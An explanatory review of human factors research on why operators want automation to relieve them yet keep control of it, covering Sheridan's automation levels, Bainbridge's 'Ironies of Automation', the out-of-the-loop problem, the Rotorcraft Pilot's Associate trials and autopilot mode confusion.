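# Why operators want to stay in control of automation they also want to use

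## The two wishes and why they conflict

People who run automated systems want the machine to take work off them, and they also want to stay in charge of it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have reported both wishes among people in cockpits and control rooms and, more recently, among users of AI software. In this literature, an operator is the person who runs or supervises a technical system and is responsible for the result, such as a pilot or a power station technician. Automation means a machine partly or fully carrying out a function that a person does or could do.

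Air traffic controllers are a typical case. Aviation Today's *how increasing levels of automation impact air traffic controllers* (2022) covers a study based on interviews, workshops and an online survey. Automation reduced the coordination effort their job required, and controllers also needed to feel in control of decisions in their work. Pilots who discussed an AI guidance system for the cockpit in *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) expressed a similar view. One was happy for the system to monitor variables and send notifications, but added that "the pilot should always be in command". These accounts describe what people say they want, which can differ from what they choose when they have the choice and from what makes person and machine perform best together.

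The finding comes chiefly from Asaf Degani and colleagues and from Christopher Miller and Harry Funk. Miller and Funk evaluated a helicopter cockpit assistant with pilots. Degani analysed accidents and, with colleagues, built formal models of how autopilots behave. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, and Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued for designs that let people hand tasks to a machine about as flexibly as they hand them to other people. An evaluation can show how some pilots got on with one machine, and an accident analysis can show how a crew lost control of one flight. None of this work measures how many operators hold both wishes, or how strongly, so the finding is a recurring observation more than a measurement.

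### Three things "control" can mean

An operator who asks for control may want to keep final authority, the power to approve, change or stop what the machine does. The pilot quoted above wanted that authority and was content to leave the monitoring to the system.

Other operators want to do the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. A wish for final authority does not explain that behaviour very well, since the operators could presumably have stepped in without running the whole process by hand.

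Control can also mean deciding how much the machine does, and when. A driver who turns cruise control on for the motorway and off in town has this kind of control, even while the system is holding the speed.

The three do not always occur together in practice. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, mention advanced emergency braking, which can activate without the driver and override them. A driver with that system does nearly all the driving but lacks final authority in the one second when the system acts. A dispatcher who approves routes for delivery robots has final authority and does none of the driving. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, similarly distinguish execution, collaboration, leadership and authority for AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that plans and carries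 out multi-step tasks for a user.

A design that satisfies one of these wishes can frustrate another, so it matters which one a person means. A machine that stops to ask for approval protects the operator's final authority but does nothing for someone who misses doing the work. The wish to do the work can also make results worse. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers on people and automation, includes a laboratory experiment in which people working with automation far more capable than they were felt that they contributed too little. Such people may step in more often than the task requires.

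### Levels of automation, and who sets them

Once a machine does part of the job, the operator's work becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automated system, watching it and stepping in when needed. The level of automation is how much of the task the machine does and how much say the person keeps. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on scales of these levels since the 1970s. His *Automation as alien* (2014) gives nine levels, paraphrased here with a column for what is left to the person.

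| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task | Picks one and carries it out |
| 3 | Puts the possible ways in order of priority | Picks one and carries it out |
| 4 | Recommends one way | Decides and carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Waits a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time, or lets it happen |
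| 7 | Chooses, acts and always informs the person | Learns what the computer did |
| 8 | Chooses, acts and informs only on request | Asks, or does not |
| 9 | Chooses, acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 5, the operator has full final authority, because nothing happens without a person's decision. At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time, so an operator who is busy elsewhere during that time has authority only in principle. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto.

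The scale does not specify who changes the level of automation. In adaptive automation the machine changes it, for instance when traffic becomes dense or the aircraft drifts off course, while in adaptable automation the operator does. Sheridan wrote in 2014 that aviation automation was essentially all adaptable. Adaptive automation looks attractive when operators are overloaded, because they may have no attention to spare for requesting help. But the machine then needs a quick and reliable measure of workload and a rule for how long to wait before it takes control, and Sheridan doubted that designers could easily supply either. Miller and Parasuraman favoured adaptable automation and expected it to improve awareness and even out workload, a claim that later experiments tested.

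Authority is also different from responsibility. Authority is power over what happens, while responsibility is having to answer for it afterwards, and an organisation can easily make someone responsible without giving them much authority. Sheridan pointed out that the hard cases are seldom clean hardware failures, where the equipment or its maker can be blamed. More often the weather was unusual, the software met a situation its designers had not quite foreseen, and the people involved slightly misunderstood what the automation was doing. He asked for an explicit policy on who holds authority and who holds responsibility. Until there is one, operators expect to take the blame, which gives them a plain reason, apart from pride or habit, to insist on final authority.

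### Why the two wishes compete

Suppose a machine takes over a task that used half of an operator's attention. The operator gains that half only by turning to something else. Watching the machine closely enough to catch its mistakes takes up much of the freed attention.

But final authority is of little use to an operator who isn't watching. To approve or stop an action sensibly, a person has to know what the action is and what is going on around it, which takes attention. Keeping control therefore uses some of the limited attention that operators want automation to save.

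Experiments suggest that automation can add to the operator's work. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which a completely automated task stayed part of the operator's job as an additional monitoring task. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made the whole system's performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

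*Adaptive automation*, a driving experiment, shows the reverse case. Drivers rated their workload lowest when automated steering switched itself on to help them while a second task drew their eyes from the road. They rated it higher when they monitored the automation until it forced them back into control during periods of distraction. The helpful steering was completely reliable, so drivers didn't have to pay attention to it while it was active. Such reliability is easy to arrange in a laboratory, but when steering sometimes fails, someone has to notice the failures.

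The two wishes don't always compete. Watching may take less effort than doing, which leaves the operator more attention for the wider situation. de Winter and colleagues point to driving studies in which automation improved awareness of the surroundings, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. Bainbridge describes pilots who reported planning less deeply under autopilot when the problem was in the environment, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it. They reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand while they thought. So an operator can give up control over part of the job and gain control over the whole, but the wishes still conflict if the operator wants a say in the part given up.

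Having a say in what automation does can quickly fill an operator's time, as an example with invented numbers shows. One operator supervises several unmanned vehicles at level 5 of Sheridan's scale. Each vehicle needs one approval a minute, and each approval takes 9 seconds, or 15% of the operator's time. Five vehicles take up 75%. Seven require 105%, or 63 seconds of approvals every minute, so the backlog grows by 3 seconds a minute and the operator is a minute behind after twenty minutes.

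Six vehicles need 90% of the operator's time, which may not be feasible if requests arrive at random instead of at even intervals. The standard queueing formula then gives an average wait of 40.5 seconds before the operator turns to a request, compared with 13.5 seconds for five vehicles. Two changes would save time, but both give up some control. The operator could spend 4 seconds on each approval, which reduces the load of seven vehicles to 47% but gives each request less than half the scrutiny. Or the vehicles could ask every three minutes for permission to take larger steps, which reduces the load of seven vehicles to 35% but leaves the operator with a say in a third as many decisions.

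### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Bainbridge worked at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient will try to replace them with automation, leaving them only the tasks the designers cannot think how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

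The operator usually has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the ability to do both. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes the output of a process smoothly, in a few moves, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. This loss of skill matters more because people take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Diagnosis also suffers, because an operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has not had time to get a feel for what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this.

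Operators also have trouble monitoring automation. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

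Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator. The owners of a plant install a computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear how far the operator's judgement of them can be trusted.

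Her account also partly explains why operators want to stay in control. Operators who keep their skills know that they can take over if they must. Without those skills, their job is both very boring and very responsible, with no chance to acquire what the responsibility demands. She quotes a 1972 observation of people who shared an assignment task with a computer. They let the computer do most of the task when the load was light but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy, even though that was when its help should have saved them the most work.

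The paper is a short argument drawn from other people's studies, and its evidence is uneven. The night-shift story comes from a single plant, and it doesn't establish whether the operators wanted practice, something to do, or the status of skilled work. The claim about fading skill is plausible, but de Winter and colleagues say experimental evidence for it in automation is scarce because a proper test would have to control who uses the automation over a long period. They do cite an older experiment on skill in general, in which people learned to hold a model plane level and on target. After a break of one to two years, the participants performed worse during the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of practice.

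### The out-of-the-loop problem

Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for a loss of awareness and skill that makes a person slow or unable to take over from automation. This awareness, called situation awareness, means knowing what is happening in the system and its surroundings and what is likely to happen next. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* summarises early laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel, which found that operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately.

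That doesn't show whether the problem grows as the machine does more. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment by "degree of automation", which is broader than the level of automation because a system also scores higher if it takes on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also ranked the results and calculated how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (same order).

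| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the person must take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators report it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse recovery from breakdowns. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result was borderline, and the experiments behind it were mixed: workload fell with more automation in six, rose in two and was unrelated to automation in four.

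The contrast was sharpest in the six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure rests on six experiments at most, so its exact size means little, but its direction matters for the wish to keep final authority because a recommendation already counts as choosing an action. At level 4 or 5 of Sheridan's scale, an operator decides every case but may still be losing the ability to work without the machine. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions oneself keeps a person aware of the situation.

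In the pooled data, every step up in automation seemed to add some risk after a breakdown, so no intermediate level appeared safe. The risk stayed lower while people still helped choose and carry out actions. Sheridan, by contrast, had read the research as favouring some level between manual and fully automatic.

Most of these experiments tested students, and professionals might cope better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

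Several of the people behind the meta-analysis wrote the reply. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, objected that the automation in the simulator, a system for running procedures, had never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and working automation may well help a crew deal with that. The reply added that the awareness measure covered which plant readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of being out of the loop had followed the predicted pattern. The point about the valve seems the strongest, although real crews have to handle plant faults as well as software faults. Wickens and colleagues concede that the question remains open for real work settings.

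A larger and more direct test, again with students, has since supported the effect. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 of them run a simulated air traffic sector. For half, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student worked out whether they would come too close. For the others, it resolved the conflicts itself. The automation missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups, and the students who had been doing more of the work resolved those faster. Automation that misses one conflict in five keeps people more alert than automation that almost never fails, so the experiment provides little evidence about the rare breakdowns that worried Bainbridge.

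Operators may not notice that they have drifted out of the loop, and may sincerely say that they are in control. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving systems overestimated their situation awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were actively driving.

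## A helicopter cockpit assistant that pilots could correct

### Fighter pilots who refused to be managers

In the 1980s, designers of fighter aircraft wanted automation to fly the aircraft while the pilot managed the automation and spent the time saved on parts of the mission that no machine could do. Pilots rejected the idea, according to Joe McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* (1988), a paper from a US Air Force medical research laboratory.

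Their main reason was that automation at the time flew the aircraft less well and less reliably than they did. Cockpit computers also depended on data that crews typed in or sensors supplied, and wrong data had led to accidents. McDaniel wrote that pilots had learned to distrust these systems, check them constantly and resist new aircraft in which critical functions were fully automatic.

The automation also freed little of the pilots' attention. A pilot who watches an automated function continuously can step in about one second after a malfunction, but one who is busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the fault, work out what has failed and catch up with the situation. An aircraft at 900 km/h covers 250 metres in one second and a kilometre in four, and near the ground it may crash during the longer delay. So pilots did not dare to turn to a less critical task. McDaniel's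 example was terrain-following equipment for fast, low flight. Its radar could not detect towers and wires, so the pilot still had to look out for them, and the equipment was useful only in clear daylight.

US aviation regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. McDaniel therefore treated automation as authority that the pilot lends to a machine and can take back at will. The first of his sixteen rules is that the pilot must be able to override, disable or disconnect automated functions.

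Most of these objections would weaken if the automation became reliable enough to leave alone, but the legal one would remain, because a pilot who is legally responsible for the aircraft has a reason to want authority over even a perfect machine. McDaniel does not separate these two kinds of objection. He also cites no survey or interviews, so the paper is one researcher's account of what pilots thought.

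Being able to override automation has dangers too. McDaniel describes a B-1A bomber whose automatic fuel transfer, which kept the aircraft balanced, was in manual mode. The pilot forgot this, and the cockpit gave too little warning. When the wings moved forward, the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing one of the crew.

In *Cockpit Automation*, Moss and Reising (1985) called the computer an "electronic crewmember" and argued that it and the pilot could work as a team, although they expected pilots to turn it off in some situations.

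Airline pilots expressed a similar wish for control in a survey, *Automation management strategies*. The 206 respondents strongly preferred automation that acts only with their explicit consent, and the reason they cited most was control. They were more willing to let automation act on its own when time was short, when workload was high or when the task was not very critical. These were stated preferences, however, and the people in the 1972 observation that Bainbridge quotes overrode their computer more often when they were busy. Of the pilots surveyed, 78% also said that automation had surprised them at some point, so they may want control partly to avoid surprises.

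### An assistant that guessed what the crew was doing

In the mid-1980s the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called the Pilot's Associate. An associate is software that can act on its own initiative but serves the pilot's goals. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) puts the cost at about $40 million for each of two industry teams. The Lockheed team began by agreeing ten rules for the associate's behaviour, which *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself* (Miller, 2000) gives in condensed form. The rules turned the wishes for control and relief into design requirements by stating that the pilot is always in charge and that controlling the associate must take less effort than it saves.

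The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate applied the idea to an attack and scout helicopter with two pilots. It cost about $80 million and was for a time the Army's largest research and development programme. Miller, then at Honeywell, worked on the associate's Cockpit Information Manager, which rearranged the cockpit displays. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) explains how it worked.

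The software held a model of all the tasks a crew could perform in the aircraft and alternative ways to perform them. Before take-off, the mission plan became a network of these tasks. During the flight, the pilots' actions and events outside the aircraft changed each task's status to active, expected or complete. Miller and Dorneich call this a shared task model, a hierarchy of tasks and subtasks that both person and machine can interpret. Miller later used one in the Playbook interface for drones.

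Suppose an enemy appeared while the helicopter was on its way to scout an area. If the sensors detected the enemy, the software activated a task called "actions on contact". But the sensors could not detect some threats, such as small-arms fire, so the software also compared the crew's behaviour with stored templates. If the pilots manoeuvred evasively, swung the weapons round and made certain radio calls, it could infer that they had met a threat. It could also infer a change of plan, such as a decision to attack.

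The manager recalculated the cockpit layout each time the set of active tasks changed, although the crew only occasionally saw a difference. It selected the pages on each pilot's three screens, so a weapons page might replace the copilot's flight page when an attack began. On the map, it removed navigation symbols to make room for threats and the areas they could hit, and it panned and zoomed to the relevant area. It also placed pop-up windows where they covered the least important information.

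The design also let the manager divide tasks between the crew and the machine. For example, the pilots could authorise the manager to consider giving a report on an enemy sighting to the copilot alone, to the automation with the copilot's approval, or to the automation alone. They could also mark one of these options as strongly preferred, and the manager would weigh that preference against benefits such as a lower workload.

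The manager chose between arrangements by scoring them. An arrangement lost points if it left out information the pilot needed, changed the display too much or put something where the pilot did not expect it. Miller had weighted these aims by asking pilots and engineers to compare them in pairs. The manager could still go against a pilot's expectations if the gains were large enough, so in this part of the design the pilot was not always in charge.

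### Four buttons on the instrument panel

Miller recalled in a later book chapter that pilots thought early versions of the associate helped far too readily. He had also noticed that the two pilots spent nearly a third of their time talking to each other to coordinate their intentions and plans. A human copilot who hears that the plan has changed stops helping with the old one, but the associate could only infer the plan from what the pilots did.

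The team therefore added a small display of four illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instrument panel, which let the associate take part in the coordination. The buttons showed the associate's current guess at the mission phase and at the pilot's and copilot's most important tasks, along with its own main task. A pilot who disagreed could press a button to override the guess and enter a different task.

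Miller and Dorneich compare correcting the task the software had inferred to telling a human copilot that you don't intend to attack yet and would like them to stop helping you do so. If the software wrongly inferred an attack, it might change the pages, the symbols and the map scale all at once. Correcting the task fixed the cause of these changes, so the pilot did not have to undo each one.

### What eight pilots made of it

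In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the associate in Boeing's full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. They had trained for two weeks, averaging about 14 hours in the classroom and 11 in the simulator. Each crew flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions lasting an hour to an hour and a half, with the associate on half of the flights. The advanced sensors, communications and targeting systems were the same in both conditions, so the comparison showed what the associate added.

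After the full missions, the pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire with several scales from 0 to 100.

| Workload rating | Without the associate | With the associate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 57 | 46 |
| Time pressure | 62 | 46 |
| Effort | 63 | 49 |
| Physical demand | 54 | 40 |
| Frustration | 53 | 46 |

Overall workload fell by a statistically significant amount, about a fifth, with the associate. Frustration also fell, but not significantly. Pilots rated their own performance about the same with and without the associate on the workload questionnaire. On a second questionnaire, about particular mission tasks, they rated themselves more than half a point more effective with it on a five-point scale.

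Pilots also rated the manager on five-point scales. Miller and Hannen had set a pass mark of 3.5 in advance, and three of the four display behaviours reached it. The pilots reported that the manager frequently gave them the right information at the right time and that its behaviour was almost always predictable.

The software's guesses were less dependable. In this test it estimated the crew's intent for only one task, actions on contact. Pilots said it frequently recognised this task when it should (4.15, where 4 means "frequently"). But it also activated the task when they meant to carry on past the threat, which they rated at 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then". Their ratings of how often they overrode or corrected the manager averaged in the same range. These ratings are pilots' impressions from after the flights. Miller and Hannen give no counts of wrong guesses or button presses,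 so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

The pilots could use a settings page to turn off any of the manager's behaviours before or during a mission, but all eight left everything on throughout the full missions. Miller and Hannen took this as a sign of trust. It may also mean that changing settings is a nuisance, particularly for pilots whom the system's builders had asked to evaluate it.

The team ran out of time and money before it could add task allocation to the simulation. The pilots accepted software that rearranged their screens, but the test did not show whether they would accept the manager giving one of their tasks to a machine. That would have been much closer to what the fighter pilots had refused.

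Better equipment could also lower workload ratings without an associate. In another simulation for the same programme, four crews flew with either basic or advanced equipment, and rated their workload lower and their situation awareness higher with the advanced equipment (Heers and Casper, 1998, *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*). A fall in workload shows that something helped, but it is little evidence of whether the pilots felt in charge.

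Boeing (1999) later announced that a prototype Apache helicopter had logged more than 90 flight hours with the associate. The next year, Ramon Lopez reported in Flight International that the Army planned to install it in upgraded Apaches. Neither source gives figures for how often pilots corrected it in the air.

### Miller and Funk's case for a machine that takes correction

Miller and Funk presented their view of such systems in a 2001 paper, "Associates with etiquette". Its text does not seem to be available online, so its exact claims and evidence are hard to check. Funk and Miller's *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition*, also from 2001, draws on the helicopter project to argue that a pilot might not trust even a machine that always guessed correctly.

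Earlier research had found that people who can adjust a system themselves use only a small fraction of the adjustments available, because making them or learning how to make them is extra work. Adaptive automation seems to solve this by making the adjustments itself, but it will then sometimes do things the user did not expect or want, even if they are technically right.

Funk and Miller link how well the system adapts to the situation with how much work the user must do and how unpredictable the system is. For the system to adapt better, the user must do more to manage it, accept more surprises, or both. Funk and Miller think it is probably impossible, in a complex setting, to both reduce workload and keep the system perfectly predictable. This is another reason why operators' wish to use automation conflicts with their wish to control it, and it applies even to a machine that never makes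 a mistake.

They then ask the reader to imagine flying a fighter in combat with a partner, human or machine, that silently supplies the correct information every time. They expect that a pilot would trust this partner more if the pilot could state an intention, correct the partner and see it adapt. Their example is a driver who decides to stop for milk on the way home. When the car's navigation system then gives an instruction to turn right, the driver cannot tell whether the turn leads to the shop unless something shows that the system has accounted for the errand.

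The driver mainly needs to know what destination the system is working towards, while the fighter pilot also wants to be able to change what the partner does.

Besides these examples, Funk and Miller rely on research into how human cockpit crews work together and on the helicopter simulations. They point out that workload fell and pilots accepted the associate despite its wrong guesses. They write only that the four-button display "may have influenced these results". In his later chapter, Miller wrote that adding the display seemed to have improved the combined performance of crew and machine, and to have improved acceptance even more. The 1999 conference paper contains only ratings, because the team was still analysing its performance data.

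Miller and Dorneich write that operators were often unwilling to use associate systems in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them. Refusing to use a system is better evidence of a wish for control than a high score on a questionnaire. But they describe their claim as an opinion, based on years of working on such programmes, and do not say how many operators refused or in what circumstances.

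They also observed that users' first ideas about how they would like to interact with an associate often changed after even a fairly short time using a real one. If so, the fighter pilots of the 1980s might have changed their minds after flying with a good associate, and pilots who liked the idea at first might have come to dislike it.

### Machine manners and reliability

Miller used "etiquette" to mean the behaviour people expect from someone in a particular role, not only politeness. In his rules of 2000, he advised designers to make errors very easy to override and to let the person point out a mistake, after which the machine should get out of the way.

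Parasuraman and Miller tested one part of this in an experiment published in 2004. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, flew a flight simulator with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand. Automation monitored the engines and advised them what to check when it detected a possible fault. Its advice was correct for either six or eight out of ten faults.

The well-mannered version gave five seconds' warning before offering advice. It stayed silent if the person was already making the check, and it waited until one check was finished before suggesting another. The bad-mannered version gave advice without warning, even about checks already under way, and urged people to start the next check before they had finished the current one.

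People diagnosed more faults correctly when the advice was more reliable, and also when it was well mannered. They did almost as well with well-mannered advice that was 60% reliable as with ill-mannered advice that was 80% reliable. The difference was not statistically significant, although an experiment with sixteen participants could easily have missed a real one. Ratings of trust followed the same pattern.

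The bad-mannered version took away people's control over the order and pace of their work, so their dislike of it is consistent with a wish for control. But interruption alone may not have been the problem. Four more people received general reminders to keep an eye on the engines. The reminders came either with a warning and only when people were free, or at any moment. The timing made no significant difference, though four people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Parasuraman and Miller concluded that people could ignore a general reminder more easily than an instruction to do what they were already doing.

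In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, Guyton (2021) tried to reproduce the benefit with 208 students. The students used an automated assistant to match either taxis with customers or friendly military units with enemy ones. The tasks were otherwise the same, but the military one was meant to feel more important.

| Correct decisions | Good manners | Bad manners |
|---|---|---|
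| Military task | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| Taxi task | 64.3% | 68.9% |

Good manners made no difference in the military task, and in the taxi task the students did better when the assistant had bad manners. Guyton, however, varied only the feedback after each decision. One version praised and encouraged the students and the other blamed them, with matching colours and punctuation. Neither version interrupted or hurried the students. Together, the experiments suggest that something other than a friendly tone helped in the flight simulator. Guyton's task may also have been a weak test, since raising the assistant's reliability from 60% to 80% added only 2.4 percentage points to the students' accuracy.

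### Control or information?

The four buttons in the helicopter showed pilots what the software had inferred and let them change it. Pilots rated the display highly, with an average of 4.25 out of 5, but we cannot tell from that rating whether they valued the information or the control.

Pilots rated the button for the phase of the mission 4.4, the buttons for their own task and the copilot's task 4.3 each, and the button for the associate's task 4.0. If they had mainly wanted to keep the associate in check, one might expect them to rate the button for its task highest, but they rated it lowest. The high score for the copilot's task suggests that the display also helped the two humans keep track of each other. But with eight pilots, differences this small could be chance.

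No crew flew with the associate but without the display, so the drop in workload can only be attributed to the associate as a whole. The pilots might have accepted the associate just as readily without the buttons. Separating the effect of information from the effect of control would have required at least one more condition, in which pilots could read the same four lines of text but not change them.

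*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. In the experiment, 24 US Army aviators worked on several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation that could take over tasks as workload changed. The display was either transparent, showing what the automation was doing and why, or opaque, showing neither. The handover to automation was either voluntary or forced, and each aviator tried all four combinations.

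Trust depended mainly on whether the handover was voluntary (p = .002), and the transparent display did not raise trust significantly (p = .098). Voluntary handovers also helped aviators keep their understanding of the situation as tasks were handed over. The transparent display increased their workload, presumably because it gave them more to read. The best combination overall was an opaque display with voluntary handovers, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones.

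This is fairly good evidence that control matters to pilots apart from information, and that more information can reduce the relief they want from automation. But it doesn't settle what happened in the helicopter, because the aviators controlled when automation took over a task, whereas the helicopter pilots corrected the assistant's guess about what they were doing. The helicopter's four short lines of text also take less reading than an explanation of the automation's reasons. Finally, a voluntary handover provides some information, because a person who has just agreed to it knows that it is happening.

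*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the same laboratory, compared how much 17 military aviators said they trusted automation with how much they used it. Reported trust did not predict use, which is a reason not to rely on ratings. Starting the automation on their own initiative did more to keep the aviators using it than starting it in response to a prompt. They may have liked being in control, or they may have turned it on when it was most useful. Those who used it more scored higher on the tasks but, unlike the helicopter crews in 1998, did not report a lower workload.

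## Airliner autopilots and control that pilots only seem to have

### Why the same input can do different things

The helicopter pilots of 1998 could read the associate's guess about their task and correct it. Airline pilots also have authority over their autopilot and can disconnect it, but they sometimes cannot tell how it will respond to an instruction they are about to give. The usual reason is that an autopilot has modes, which are states that determine how it responds to a given input, so the same dial or button can have different effects at different times.

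*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) begins with a remote control that works a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone presses the recorder's button and then "play" to start a film. The phone rings and they press "mute", but the sound stays on, because muting is a television function and the remote is still in recorder mode. Nothing on the remote shows which mode it is in, so the user has to remember which device they last selected.

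The main example comes from Degani's own driving. He was in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the rain stopped, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and the car had no light to remind him. He took his foot off the pedal, expecting to coast down the ramp and turn slowly into a usually busy junction. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control started driving it again, and he lost control as it sped into the junction, which was luckily empty.

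If the driver had switched the cruise control on without setting a speed, the car slowed down when he lifted his foot from the accelerator. If he had set a speed and was overriding it with the pedal, lifting his foot made the car slow to that speed and then hold it. The switches looked identical in both cases, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly had to remember what he had done earlier to know which would happen. Andre and Degani argue that a display should spare drivers from having to remember.

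An airliner has many more modes than a car. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, point out that a complex machine has several subsystems, each in its own mode, so its full status is the list of active modes. They trace mode confusion to misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, or failing to predict what the next mode change will do.

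A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). If 8 of them governed thrust, 8 direction and 9 height (an invented split), they could combine in 576 ways, though an autopilot would not allow all of these. The same researchers found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitudes from the programmed flight plan. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) describes a study by NASA, Honeywell and the University of Colorado that found 289 rules for the transitions between vertical modes alone, probably more than most pilots could memorize.

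Mode confusion also appears often in safety records. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues cite a list of 184 incidents and accidents involving mode awareness that the magazine Aviation Week published in 1995. The list shows that the problem extended beyond a few badly trained crews, but calculating a rate would require the number of flights.

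### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Anchorage to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Barshi (2024) writes in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that the loss was probably due in part to the pilots not recognising that the autopilot had stayed in heading mode, and refers readers to Degani's analysis of the flight in his book *Taming HAL* (2004).

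In heading mode the autopilot holds a compass direction, and in navigation mode it follows the planned route. Even after a pilot selected navigation mode, the autopilot would keep holding the heading until the aircraft came within 7.5 miles (14 km) of the route. According to Aviation Today, radar data show that the aircraft never turned towards the route and so never met this condition.

The crew may have forgotten to select navigation mode, or they may have selected it and assumed that it would engage as usual. Radar cannot show the position of a cockpit switch, so the evidence does not establish which happened. In the second case, the crew had given the right instruction and could have turned the aircraft by hand at any time during the flight. They had no reason to do so, because they thought the autopilot was already following the route.

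Barshi concludes from cases like this one that a system should show its present state, any change about to happen, and any expected change whose conditions have not been met. The last is easy to leave out because designers naturally think about announcing events, and here the important fact was that an event had not happened.

### The Degani–Heymann method

In the late 1990s Degani, then at San Jose State University and NASA's Ames Research Center, began working with Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel. They wanted a way to find such traps on paper, before anyone flew the aircraft. They set out their reasoning in a 2000 conference paper, *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, using a real autopilot as an example.

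The analyst first describes the machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A typical rule is that if the pilot presses a certain button in cruise mode while a descent profile is armed, the autopilot goes into descent mode. Some transitions happen without any action from the pilot when the aircraft reaches a certain height or speed. This description suits autopilots because more than 80% of their code consists of such logical statements, and the rest consists of continuous equations.

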